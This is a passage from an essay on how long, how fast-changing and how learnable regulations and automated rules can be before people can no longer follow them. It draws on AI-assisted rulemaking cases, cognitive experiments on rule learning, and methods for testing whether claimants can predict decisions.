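Word counts are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they give every word equal weight. McLaughlin mentions a federal agency that deleted a part of the code that only cross-referenced its parent department's rules on freedom of information, which shortened the code without changing anyone's duties. A strict word limit could also push drafters to remove worked examples first, even though an example might double the length of a benefits rule and halve the time people need to understand it.

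Researchers therefore often count restrictions, meaning each use of "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" or "required". California's code looks much bigger relative to the federal code by this measure, because it has a fifth as many words but more than a third as many restrictions (395,129 against 1.09 million). It has one restriction for every 54 words, compared with about one for every 95 in the federal code. The recent federal cut was also larger by this measure, at 9,751 restrictions or 0.87 per cent.

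Restriction counts are an imperfect measure of how much people need to learn. "The department must publish an annual report" counts as one restriction, although it requires nothing of the public. "Builders must comply with the fire manual" also counts as one, even if the manual is 900 pages long. "A household is eligible if its income is below $30,000" counts as none, yet anyone who might claim the benefit needs to know it. A housing ministry could therefore have few restrictions and still run a scheme that no claimant could follow.

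Governments sometimes count official actions instead, which can be very misleading. US agencies were under orders to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation. In the first eight months of the 2025 fiscal year, the White House office that reviews regulations counted 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. But only 218 of the 646 affected the code. Others dealt with guidance, such as manuals, memos and answers to frequently asked questions, which McLaughlin calls regulatory "dark matter". McLaughlin wants several measures used together, plus an audit based on reading each rule to see what it does.

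Any limit on an automated system's rules has to count every threshold and exception that the software applies to people, wherever the agency stores it. If the limit covered only the published rules, the agency could avoid it by moving details into a settings file or a staff manual.

Cross-references affect how much a person must read to settle a single question. If every provision refers to three others, someone who follows the references for two steps may have to read 13 provisions (1 + 3 + 9), and someone who follows them for three steps may have to read 40. Two rulesets of equal length can therefore require very different amounts of reading. *Exploring the Complexity of the Code of Federal Regulations* (Jeong, Yoon and Youn, 2025) extends earlier research on the complexity of legal codes to regulations.

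Only some of the rules apply to any one person. Building standards make up almost a fifth of California's restrictions, and people who never build anything can ignore most of them. If less than 7 per cent of the federal code applied to someone, that person could read their share within Yudkowsky's month. But Yudkowsky did not think that even a professional lawyer who did nothing else could memorise all the regulations that applied to them personally.

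Software that knows someone's age, job and address can pick out the rules that currently bind them, but people also need to know rules that do not bind them yet. A tenant thinking of opening a bakery needs to know the rules on food hygiene and shop leases before she decides, and a list based on her present situation would include neither. A better measure would be how long a typical person in each role, such as a tenant or a small employer, would take to read the rules that bind them and the rules on choices such people often consider.

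### Short rules and hidden complexity

Some long rulesets are easy to learn because they follow a pattern. Suppose the city with 3,000 streets allows two hours' parking on odd-numbered streets and four hours on even-numbered ones. It may need 3,000 signs, but one sentence states all the rules. If a clerk had chosen the hours street by street, no single sentence would state them all. The Kolmogorov complexity of a ruleset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nobody can calculate this exactly in general, but compressing a file of the rules gives an upper bound.

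By this measure, Maxwell's equations are far simpler than a judge's reasoning, but people find the judge easier to predict because, as Yudkowsky noted, the judge thinks much as they do. For learnability, the size of a ruleset therefore depends on how much people have to add to what they already know, which differs from person to person. A recent immigrant has much more to learn to follow the rule "Dress respectfully in court" than someone who grew up nearby.

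The reader who worried about living under an alien mind thought most of the improved rules people want would be simple only on the surface. The reader suggested that a system applying such rules should at least seem like a person, because human brains are good at reasoning about people.

That suggestion could easily backfire, because a friendly face helps people predict a system only if its decisions resemble a person's. Otherwise, people will make confident but wrong predictions. The complaint about hidden complexity is sound, though, so a designer cannot judge how simple a rule is by the length of its text alone. A short text can be the whole rule if people already share the judgement needed to fill it in, but if the missing detail exists only in a model, the public has not seen the rest of the rule.

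### How much change people can follow

People who have learned a ruleset also have to keep up with its changes. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can plan, and frequent amendments disrupt plans just as unpredictable judgments do. If a fraction r of the text changes each year, a ruleset of N words produces rN words of changes a year. A person who has time to read W words of changes a year can therefore keep up only if the ruleset is no longer than W/r words.

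Someone who spends ten hours a year on legal changes can read 150,000 words. If 10 per cent of the text changes every year, they can keep up with a ruleset of at most 1.5 million words.

| Share of the text that changes | Largest ruleset, at ten hours of reading a year |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year | 15 million words |
| 2 per cent a year | 7.5 million |
| 5 per cent a year | 3 million |
| 10 per cent a year | 1.5 million |
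| All of it once a year | 150,000 |
| All of it once a month | 12,500 |
| All of it every day | about 410 |

If more than about 2 per cent of the rules change each year, the need to keep up with changes restricts the number of rules more than Yudkowsky's one-month limit does. A system that rewrote all its rules every day could have only about a page of them.

The formula also lets a smaller ruleset change faster. Reading a 150,000-word ruleset that was entirely replaced every year would take as much time as reading the changes to a 15-million-word code that changed by 1 per cent a year. An agency that wants to keep experimenting therefore has a good reason to keep its rules few. Doing so also lessens the risk that a limit on change could trap people with bad rules, which was part of Yudkowsky's reason for not building his suggestions into an AI at the start.

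The net change in a code's length is a poor measure of how much its rules have changed. If an agency deletes 5 million words and adds 4.4 million, the code shrinks by 600,000 words, but people have 4.4 million new words to read and must also find out what was deleted. In 2025 the US government published 61,584 pages in the Federal Register, its daily journal of rules and notices. McLaughlin describes this total, about 246 pages per working day, as slightly low for a president's first year. McLaughlin and Dariel Rozinsky audited 2,334 final rules and classed 481 as deregulatory, but 128 of those were only delays. A delay gives people a new date to remember, and they usually still have to learn the old rule later.

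Small edits can have large effects. If a benefits agency changes the definition of "household" by ten words, it may change the meaning of 300 other provisions. The agency should count all the text whose effect has changed. An annual increase in a benefit rate is different, because claimants have one new number to look up and the other rules work as before.

People also spend time checking whether the rules have changed. Five minutes every working day adds up to almost 21 hours a year, more than twice the ten-hour budget, even if no rules change. An agency could spare people most of this checking by introducing all non-urgent changes on one fixed date a year.

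The budget has to cover all the systems that govern a person. If 20 automated systems each required ten hours a year to follow their updates, keeping up would take 200 hours. Dividing ten hours equally among them leaves 30 minutes per system, enough to read 7,500 words of changes. If 10 per cent of each ruleset changed every year, each could be at most 75,000 words long.

### Drafting at the speed of a machine

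Until recently, the work of drafting limited how fast governments could make rules. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini, Google's AI model, to do much of that work. Writing a complex federal regulation can take months or years. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to notes of a meeting, he also said that the department did not need "even a very good rule" and that "we're flooding the zone".

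A person can read about 5,000 words in 20 minutes. Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that final rules often run to hundreds of pages. If Zerzan was right about drafting speed, the department could draft rules faster than anyone could read them.

Much of that text would be explanation. At a demonstration before more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter asked for a topic and had Gemini write a notice proposing a rule on it. One employee recalled that the result lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the text in the introductions to the department's rules as "word salad". These introductions do not add to the code, but people have to read them to learn why a rule exists, which is harder if a machine has padded them.

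The department's later AI policy, dated 26 August (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), is more cautious than Zerzan. When staff use AI for a final official document, a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate the results, but the policy sets no limit on how many rules the department may draft. It also requires prompts and outputs to be deleted after seven days, though staff must first move any official records into a proper archive. The published text still gives its effective date as the placeholder "JULY XX, 2026", which suggests that human review can miss errors.

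By then the department was also using AI to process public comments. US agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect whether they are favourable. According to Smith (2026), in *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*, deputy secretary Steven Bradbury said in July that this was speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest tens of thousands of comments.

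AI-drafted rules are hard to count. Law professor Bridget Dooling writes that US agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific cases (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). The Federal Register's page count for 2025 shows no large increase, but it covers the year before the department's plan became public.

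Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes two limits on agencies' use of AI. Agencies should generate no more AI text than their staff have time to review properly, and they should not use AI where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking that it fits every relevant precedent would mean doing the research again. The second limit becomes harder to meet as the body of rules grows, because a new rule could contradict more existing ones.

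This brake protects the quality of each rule, and it would slow the department down. It would not make the rules learnable, because an agency can hire more reviewers without giving the public more time to read. The same principle should extend to the people who must follow the rules. Legislatures find it hard to impose such limits on themselves, but a drafting system could enforce them automatically. Before accepting a draft, the software would calculate the new length of the ruleset and the total text changed that year. It would reject the draft if either figure exceeded its limit, unless the drafter removed or postponed something else.

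The economist James Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI increases how much agencies can produce without changing their incentives, so they may produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions. AI could also weaken public comments as a check on agencies. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so an agency could infer that the sender had something at stake. Even before generative AI, investigators found that almost 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated. If agencies start to discount all comments, people with real knowledge will have less reason to write them, and bad rules will meet less resistance.

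The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in planning for continuous change. Its cabinet approved an AI-based system for developing legislation, which the Dubai Media Office calls a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem". Officials expected AI to cut the time for drafting, reviewing and enacting laws by up to 70 per cent, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. A government white paper followed in January 2026. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a plan that includes a live digital copy of the country's whole regulatory system, which would monitor changes in real time, simulate their effects on the economy and society, and propose amendments.

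If each law takes 70 per cent less time, the same staff can handle 3.3 times as many. If they did, and annual turnover rose from 3 per cent to 10, the largest ruleset that someone could keep up with in ten hours a year would fall from 5 million words to 1.5 million. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* reports that the government has already updated 90 per cent of its federal legislation, although an update may be as small as one amended clause.

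The government seems to be aware of the danger. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its stated principles put the coherence and clarity of legislation ahead of "faster law" and require human oversight. The system proposes amendments continuously, so whether coherence and clarity stay ahead of speed will depend on how many amendments officials accept. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported that the government was still developing the system in November 2026.

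### Using AI to remove rules

The same technology can search for rules to delete. RegLab uses AI to look for obsolete requirements in all 3 billion words of American law, a job that would take one person at least a century. One of its examples is a yearly report that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must send to Congress about a $1 coin programme. The mint stopped making the coins for circulation in 2011. The Federal Reserve has asked every year to stop writing the report, but Congress has not agreed.

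In this case, people had found the problem without AI, but Congress had not voted to fix it. Deleting the requirement would save officials some work, but it wouldn't make the law easier to learn, because ordinary citizens were never going to read that requirement. Cleaning up dead rules is worthwhile and carries little risk, but it tends to remove the parts of the law that bothered people least.

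Other projects aim to cut rules that are still in use. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that in July 2025 the governor of Virginia told all state agencies to use an AI tool from Vulcan Technologies to try to cut regulation by a third. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) aimed to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations and draft the paperwork. Half of the 107 million words of federal regulation would still take more than seven months to read at 16 hours a day.

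DOGE's tool for this was SweetREX, named after the undergraduate who created it. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* reports that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. Staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to justify their objections in writing. The campaign group Public Citizen is less certain about what happened, and says the housing department has not commented on whether it deployed the tool.

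If officials must give reasons only when they reject a proposed deletion, deletion becomes the easy choice. An official can approve 50 deletions in the time it takes to defend one rule. For a rule that protects people, such as a limit on how fast a landlord can evict a tenant, it would be safer to require whoever wants to remove it to explain what will happen to those who rely on it.

A court case from May 2026 shows how badly such a review can go. Two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE then adopted the answers and terminated more than 1,400 grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that one reason given for flagging a project was that it would explore black life and geography during slavery. The court found the terminations unconstitutional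 and did not accept that ChatGPT was to blame, because DOGE had chosen the tool and written the question. The case concerned grants, not regulations, but a reviewer who asks a model whether a rule is "unnecessary" also makes the decision depend mostly on how the model interprets one vague word.

Mistakes of this kind add to turnover. If an agency deletes a rule and a court restores it a year later, people have to learn two changes and the ruleset is no smaller. The National Academy of Public Administration (2023) reported more modest advice to start with pilot projects that use algorithms to review old rules, and to apply the lessons before using AI on new ones. This seems sensible as long as someone who understands each rule checks the suggestions.

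So far the pruning has had little effect on the total. McLaughlin's 0.57 per cent is the net change in the federal code under an administration that had made deregulation a priority. AI makes it easier both to add rules and to remove them, and someone is usually pressing for the additions. Without a limit on the total, easier removal may not shorten the code.

### What a short code leaves out

Long rules often exist because short ones treat different people alike. In a comment on *Free to Optimize*, one reader claimed that the best tax code would take about a page. It would list tax brackets, linked to inflation, and important deductions, such as charitable donations. Income between $20,000 and $40,000 would be taxed at 20 per cent, and income between $40,000 and $80,000 at 25 per cent.

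The next reader wanted to confirm that each rate would apply only to the income inside its bracket. Otherwise, someone who earned $40,000 instead of a dollar less would pay 25 per cent on all of it instead of 20, and so lose $2,000. Another reader replied that this is what tax brackets mean. On that reading, and assuming that the 10 per cent band ends at $10,000, a person earning $40,000 would owe $6,000, compared with $10,000 if the top rate applied to everything. The page was short partly because its author had left this convention unstated.

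Another reader guessed that there was a more than 99 per cent chance that any politically viable set of deductions would exceed a page, and a more than 80 per cent chance that a tax system people would like to live under would need well over several dozen pages. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a popular benefit for low-paid workers, takes up several pages by itself. The one-page text also left out a definition of income and whether companies would be taxed. If the text leaves these questions open, officials or software will have to answer them.

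This objection is strong against a very tight limit. Suppose a benefits agency considers a 100-word exception for people who have just left hospital. If a million claimants each spend 24 seconds reading it, the total is about 6,700 hours. If it helps 2,000 people, each must gain something worth at least 3.3 hours of other people's time to justify the reading. Most exceptions that prevent someone from losing their rent money would easily meet that standard. One exception takes very little time to read, and the harm comes from having thousands of them. The Mercatus Center quotes a study that makes the same point about warning labels. A label about a minor risk may be useful by itself, but it can distract people from more important warnings.

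The agency can reduce the burden further by putting the exception where the right people will see it. Most claimants need only a line saying that special rules apply after a hospital stay, and the 2,000 people affected can read the rest. So the strictest limit should apply to the short core that everyone has to learn, including the lines that point to other rules. Detailed rules for particular groups can have a looser limit, based on how much time people in each group have. Yudkowsky's month is a reasonable outer limit for everything that might concern one person, but it is far too long for the core.

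This arrangement helps with crude rules but does less to limit discretion. A drafter facing a word limit can always replace a table of cases with "as appropriate". The ruleset gets shorter, but an official or a model then makes the decisions the table used to settle. The city's instruction to "Park considerately" would satisfy any limit on length. An agency that limits the length of its rules therefore also needs to check how well people who have read them can predict its decisions.

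## Testing whether people can learn the rules and predict decisions

The reading times in the previous section are for reading every rule once. Learning takes longer, because people forget or misunderstand some of what they read and need practice before they can apply a rule to a new case. According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* (2023), people without legal training typically recalled about 38 per cent of what they had read in a legal document and 45 to 50 per cent of a plain English version. Lawyers recalled about 45 per cent of the original and more than 50 per cent of the plain version.

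Plain writing therefore brought ordinary readers to about the level lawyers reached with the original. That is a large gain from editing, but readers still failed to recall about half of the content, so an agency cannot make a big ruleset learnable by improving style alone.

### Why legal text is hard to remember

These figures come from a series of studies by the cognitive scientists Martínez, Mollica and Gibson. In their 2022 paper, *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, they analysed about 10 million words and found that contracts contain far more rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capitals and "centre-embedded" clauses than other kinds of English. They then ran two experiments with 184 people, who recalled and understood less of the excerpts that had these features. Centre-embedded clauses hurt recall the most. Adams Drafting's *A Comparative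 Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know* criticises the counting of features, but that criticism does not apply to the experiments.

A centre-embedded clause interrupts a sentence before the reader has reached its point. A benefits rule might read: "A household whose total income, meaning the earnings of every adult who has lived at the address for more than 28 days other than full-time students, exceeds $30,000 is not eligible." The reader has to remember "total income" for 21 words before reaching its verb, "exceeds". The rule is easier to read as "A household is not eligible if its total income exceeds $30,000", followed by a second sentence that defines total income. MIT's *Objection, no one can understand what you’re saying* includes a similar rewrite of a clause about severance pay.

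The experiments suggest that the limits of working memory cause much of the difficulty, more than a lack of legal knowledge does. This helps agencies, because simplifying sentences is much easier than teaching the public law. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, examined every law that Congress passed from 1951 to 2022 and concluded that efforts to simplify them had largely failed. He also found that people asked to write an official law used more convoluted language than people who wrote an unofficial text with equally complex content, perhaps to signal authority. People who edited an existing document wrote no more convolutedly than people who started from scratch, which is evidence against the team's earlier suspicion that the style comes from lawyers copying old documents and adding to them.

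### Which rules are hard to learn

Some rules are hard to learn even when there are no difficult sentences to read. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) invented amoebae that varied in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei, and used a logical rule to define each species. Participants studied a screen of examples and non-examples for 10 to 20 seconds, then saw every possible amoeba in random order and said which ones belonged to the species. The experiments covered 41 types of rule and 215 people.

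Feldman measured each rule by its Boolean complexity, the number of conditions in the shortest logical formula equivalent to it. Suppose a benefit goes to anyone who is over 60 and disabled, or over 60 and not disabled. This formula has four conditions, but disability makes no difference, so it can be shortened to "over 60", which has a complexity of 1. If the benefit instead goes to people who are both over 60 and disabled, or neither, the formula can't be shortened and the complexity is 4.

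Three yes-or-no facts define eight kinds of household. A rule that lets four of them qualify can have a complexity from 1 ("over 60") to 10 (households for which none or exactly two of the facts are true). People find the second rule much harder to learn. Across the experiments, accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group was labeled "examples". Together, the two effects explained about half of the variation in scores. So if nine in ten households qualify for a benefit, it may help to teach people which households don't.

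Feldman's participants had to work out each rule from examples, so his result is better evidence about rules that people must find for themselves than about rules that someone explains to them. An official can state the rule with a complexity of 10 in one short sentence, because English has words for counting that Feldman's logical formulas lack. In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but noted its restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise.

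Participants in a later set of experiments could read the rules throughout. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) told people that a computer had learned which foods or medicines suited various aliens. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. The rules were a list, and each line paired some conditions with a recommendation. The researchers varied the list and measured how long people took to answer correctly.

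| Change to the list of rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a relevant condition | no clear effect |

A new concept thus took people as much time as five or six new lines. A word limit would treat a ten-word definition and a ten-word rule alike, so an agency should probably also limit how many terms it defines.

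Of the questions tested, people found it easiest to predict a recommendation from the rules. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one fact would change the result, and they made more mistakes. Benefit recipients have to answer this harder kind of question when deciding whether to accept a second job, so a test that covers only fixed cases will overstate how well people can plan.

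Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when each line spelled out a recurring combination of conditions than when the combination had its own name, defined once at the top. They had expected the names to help. The result seems to conflict with the contract experiments, where moving definitions into separate sentences improved recall. One explanation is that people using the alien rules had to jump between a definition and the line that used it, whereas people reading a contract only had to take in the text. An agency could write its rules both ways and test which version its claimants use better.

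### Acting on one new rule among many

People may understand a new rule and still fail to act on it because of the other rules around it. In *Complex Tax Incentives*, Abeler and Jäger (2015) paid 277 people at the University of Nottingham to move sliders on a screen. Participants earned a fixed amount for each slider, paid taxes and received subsidies, and had to decide in advance how many sliders to move. One group faced 2 tax rules and the other 22. The economists designed the two systems so that, in both, moving 58 sliders earned participants the most and a small mistake cost them the same amount.

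In the first round, 34 per cent of people in the simple system, which had 2 rules, chose exactly 58, compared with 1.7 per cent in the complex system, which had 22. Over the whole experiment, people in the complex system earned 23 per cent less. In each of the next two rounds, the economists added one more tax or subsidy, identical for both groups, and gave everyone four minutes to read it. The typical person in the simple system cut their output by 17 sliders, which was the right response for someone who had started at the best number, while the typical person in the complex system cut theirs by only 12. People in the complex system left their choice unchanged 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent in the simple one.

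The previous section measured the burden of change by the number of words that change, which would make the new tax equally easy for both groups. Abeler and Jäger's result implies that the same amendment is harder for people to handle when the existing ruleset is larger, so a large ruleset needs to change even more slowly than the word count suggests. People were also about as likely to ignore a big change as a small one, so an agency cannot assume that they will notice the most important changes.

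The experiment lasted under an hour and gave no feedback between rounds, so people might do better with practice. However, Abeler and Jäger cite an official estimate that at least 2.2 million Americans overpaid their federal taxes because they did not itemise their deductions.

Following a rule can be tiring even for someone who knows it. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, paid people to carry out step-by-step rules and then asked how much they would pay to avoid doing it again. They strongly disliked complexity, though experience with a rule and how it was presented also mattered.

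### What people assume the rules are

Outside the laboratory, people rarely study the law. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, studied four American states, each with an unusual criminal law. They gave 203 university employees in those states four short stories and asked whether their state would punish the person in each story.

| What the person in the story did | Where it was a crime | Expected punishment, in states with the unusual law | Expected punishment, in the other states |
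|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an unconscious mugging victim | Wisconsin only | 36% | 39% |
| Failed to report a friend who had committed a felony | South Dakota only | 80% | 76% |
| Killed an attacker when they could have driven away | North Dakota and Wisconsin | 79% | 71% |
| Shot a retreating burglar to recover property | All except Texas | 49% | 77% |

In the first three stories, a state's law made no significant difference to what its residents believed the law was. These people had lived in their states for 28 years on average and had more education than most residents. Their own opinions about whether the person deserved punishment predicted their answers. They seem to have assumed that the law matched their opinions.

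Texans were the exception and did expect more leniency for shooting the burglar. Darley and colleagues suspect that this was because the legislature had followed local opinion, rather than because Texans had learned the law. The difference between Texas and the other states disappeared once they accounted for people's attitudes to defending property.

In *Law, Belief, and Aspiration*, Rowell (2017) tested the same suspicion more widely by asking 869 people in six states about ten of their own state's laws. A review of that work in the online law journal Jotwell also mentions two studies by Pauline Kim, in which workers in several states overestimated how well the law protected their jobs. Workers who wrongly believe that an employer needs a good reason to fire them have little incentive to negotiate for a contract that requires one.

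People will bring the same assumptions to an automated system. If a benefits program counts a grandmother's birthday cheque as income, many claimants will guess that it doesn't, and nothing will prompt them to check. An agency should therefore spend most of its teaching time on rules that people would guess wrong. It can easily find these rules by asking people to guess before they read anything.

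### Working out unpublished rules

Some people have no rules to read. A courier for a delivery app may see which orders the app offers, but not how it chooses them. The courier has to infer the rule from outcomes, like the drivers in the first section who learned a secret two-hour parking limit from their fines.

In *On the complexity of forming mental models*, Kendall and Oprea (2024) showed people a sequence of 12 inputs, each either "a" or "b", and the output that followed each one. A fixed rule with no randomness produced the outputs. Participants then predicted the outputs for 12 more inputs. The study used eight rules, all about as simple as such rules can be. In some, the outputs repeated in a cycle regardless of the input. In others, the latest input determined the output, or a certain input made the output switch.

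People found a working rule about 40 per cent of the time, ranging from 5 per cent for the hardest rule to 76 per cent for the easiest. Many who predicted correctly could not describe the rule, even though the experimenters offered to pay them for a good description. A courier in this position could plan a shift but would struggle to write a complaint, because it is hard to object to a rule one cannot state.

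When several rules fitted the same data, people who found a fitting rule picked the simplest one more than two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a third if they had chosen at random. A courier who works only at busy times might therefore conclude that the app rewards accepting every order, when it actually rewards accepting orders at busy times, because both rules fit everything the courier has seen.

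Kendall and Oprea also compared how well several measures of complexity predicted which rules people could find. Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure from the previous section, did poorly. Measures of how much information someone must pay attention to when applying a rule did much better. So if people have to infer a rule, how much they must keep track of may matter more than the rule's length.

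*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) describes two experiments in which 40 and 220 people tried to infer abstract rules from examples. They generally succeeded, but much less often when the rules were complex. As the session went on, they started their answers sooner and their accuracy fell slightly. People who got a problem wrong often made the same mistake, so couriers who compare notes could agree on a wrong answer.

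### How many outcomes someone would need to see

Learning theory, a branch of computer science, offers a rough estimate of how much experience is enough to find a hidden rule. A standard result in the "probably approximately correct" framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is:

m = (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d))

Here m is the number of example cases that suffice, H is the set of rules the learner thinks possible, |H| is the number of rules in that set, and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner accepts getting at most a share e of future cases wrong, and a probability d of doing worse than that because the examples happened to be unhelpful.

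The formula comes from bounding the chance that an inaccurate rule matches every example. If a rule in H gets more than a share e of cases wrong, the chance that it matches one random case is less than 1 − e, and the chance that it matches m of them is less than (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). H contains at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them matches all m examples is less than |H| × exp(−em). Setting this equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

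Suppose the app looks at n yes-or-no facts about a courier and offers the best orders only to those who meet a list of conditions. The list can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there are about 3ⁿ possible rules. With 10 per cent error (e = 0.1) and 95 per cent confidence (d = 0.05), 10 facts give

m = 10 × (10 × ln 3 + ln 20) = 10 × (10.99 + 3.00) ≈ 140 cases.

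With 100 facts, about 1,130 cases are enough. A courier who received 20 offers a day would need seven working days to see 140 offers and almost 57 to see 1,130. If the platform changed its rule every month, the courier would never see enough offers to be sure of the longer rule.

The form of the rule matters even more than the number of facts. If the app can use 20 facts only in a list of conditions, 250 cases are enough. If it can treat every combination of those facts differently, the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 1,048,576, and the formula gives about 7.3 million cases, too many for any courier to learn the rule from experience. Fifty couriers who pooled their records could see 1,130 offers in little more than a day, but this would help only if the app applied the same rule to all of them.

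These numbers indicate how hard the problem is, but they do not describe how people learn. The formula assumes a learner who remembers every case and can compare it with every possible rule. With 10 facts, there are already 59,049 possible rules. The formula also assumes that the true rule is in H and never changes, that the learner can see all the relevant facts, and that the examples are a random sample of future cases. But couriers mostly see the results of their own habits. If they never refuse an order, they cannot find out what happens to people who do.

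The formula can also overestimate how many cases a person needs, because it gives a number that is always enough, and a particular rule may take far fewer. Someone who already suspects that late deliveries affect the app's decisions has far fewer than 59,049 rules to consider. Still, a courier could learn from one clear published sentence what they might not learn from 140 offers.

### Running a prediction test

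An agency that publishes its rules can directly measure how well people learn them. For example, a housing ministry could recruit people who might claim a benefit, give them the rules for a fixed time, such as one hour, and then describe households they have not seen before. The participants would predict whether the program will pay each household and roughly how much. The time allowed is the "reasonable time" that Crawford's definition did not specify, and the ministry should choose it before seeing any results.

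The same kind of test has exposed problems in software designed to be understandable. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* examined five image-recognition methods that explain each decision by showing similar features in known images. It reports that people shown these explanations could predict 96 per cent of one method's decisions but only 49 per cent of another's. The weakest method confused people by using the same features as evidence for several categories.

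To interpret a score, the ministry needs to know what people would have scored without learning anything. If the program approves 90 per cent of claims, someone who always answers "approved" will be right 90 per cent of the time. The ministry also needs to test a group that has not read the rules, because people can often guess them. In the criminal law survey, 80 per cent of South Dakotans correctly said that their state punishes people for failing to report a felon, but 76 per cent of people elsewhere wrongly said the same about their own states. The South Dakotans' high score is therefore weak evidence that they knew the law.

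A simple way to adjust for guessing is to ask how much of the possible improvement people achieved:

(taught score − untaught score) / (100 − untaught score)

Teaching that raises the score from 50 to 85 per cent achieves 70 per cent of the possible improvement, while teaching that raises it from 90 to 92 per cent achieves only 20 per cent, even though the final score is higher.

The number of answers determines how precise the score is. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a proportion p, from N independent answers, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). It is largest when p is one half. To keep it within 5 percentage points, the ministry therefore needs

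N = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2,

or 385 answers. A comparison between a taught and an untaught group needs about 770 in each to achieve the same precision, because both scores are uncertain.

The answers have to be independent, but ten answers from one person are not, because someone who misunderstands "household" will get every question about lodgers wrong. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2, ten answers each from 108 people carry about as much information as one answer each from 385 people. The ministry should also use many different households, or its result will depend on a few odd cases.

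A test should report its results by group, since an average of 80 per cent could mean that half the public scores 95 and the other half 65. Abeler and Jäger found that complexity weakened people's reactions most among those who scored lower on a measure of cognitive ability. Other obvious ways to group people are by age, first language, disability and experience with benefits. Each group needs its own 385 independent answers for the same precision, so five groups require 1,925.

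The ministry should run a second test, with new households, after a delay that matches how people use the rules. A recipient who has to report changes twice a year needs to remember for six months that a new lodger counts as a change. People only need to be able to look up other rules, so the ministry should have them answer one version of the test from memory and another with the rules at hand. People who would normally ask a chatbot should have one in the second version.

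It also helps to ask people how sure they are, because those who are confidently wrong will not look the rule up, as they could if they knew they were guessing. Asking for a rating is easy, but money gives people more reason to be honest. In *Choosing Complexity* (2026), participants chose which of two rules to follow. Success paid $6.50 under one rule and $11 under the other, and failure paid $1 under either. A person certain of following the $6.50 rule correctly should choose the $11 rule only if their chance of success with it is above 55 per cent. A ministry could offer claimants a similar choice between easy and hard cases to see whether they can judge their own ability.

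### How a test can mislead

A test with many easy cases can overstate how well people understand the rules. If 95 per cent of the test households are straightforward and people get 98 per cent of those right, they will score 95 per cent overall even if they get only 40 per cent of the difficult ones right. A random sample of real claims may well have this mix. It gives a fair estimate of how often people will be surprised by decisions, but doesn't show who they are. The ministry should also report a separate score for households close to a threshold or covered by an exception, where a wrong guess could leave someone without money for rent.

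The choice of participants can distort the result just as badly. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, excluding almost all of the others for failing the practice questions. This was reasonable for their purpose, because they were studying rules meant for trained experts and wanted to remove people who were rushing to get paid. Most of those who remained had a degree. In the longer report on the experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have raised the accuracy figures.

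Benefits law also applies to people who fail a practice question, so a ministry testing whether people can predict its decisions should count everyone who made an honest attempt, and report how many dropped out. If the 41 per cent who passed predicted 90 per cent of decisions correctly and everyone else predicted 60 per cent, the average would be 72 per cent, but counting only those who passed would give 90 per cent. Testing the ministry's own caseworkers instead would be even more misleading.

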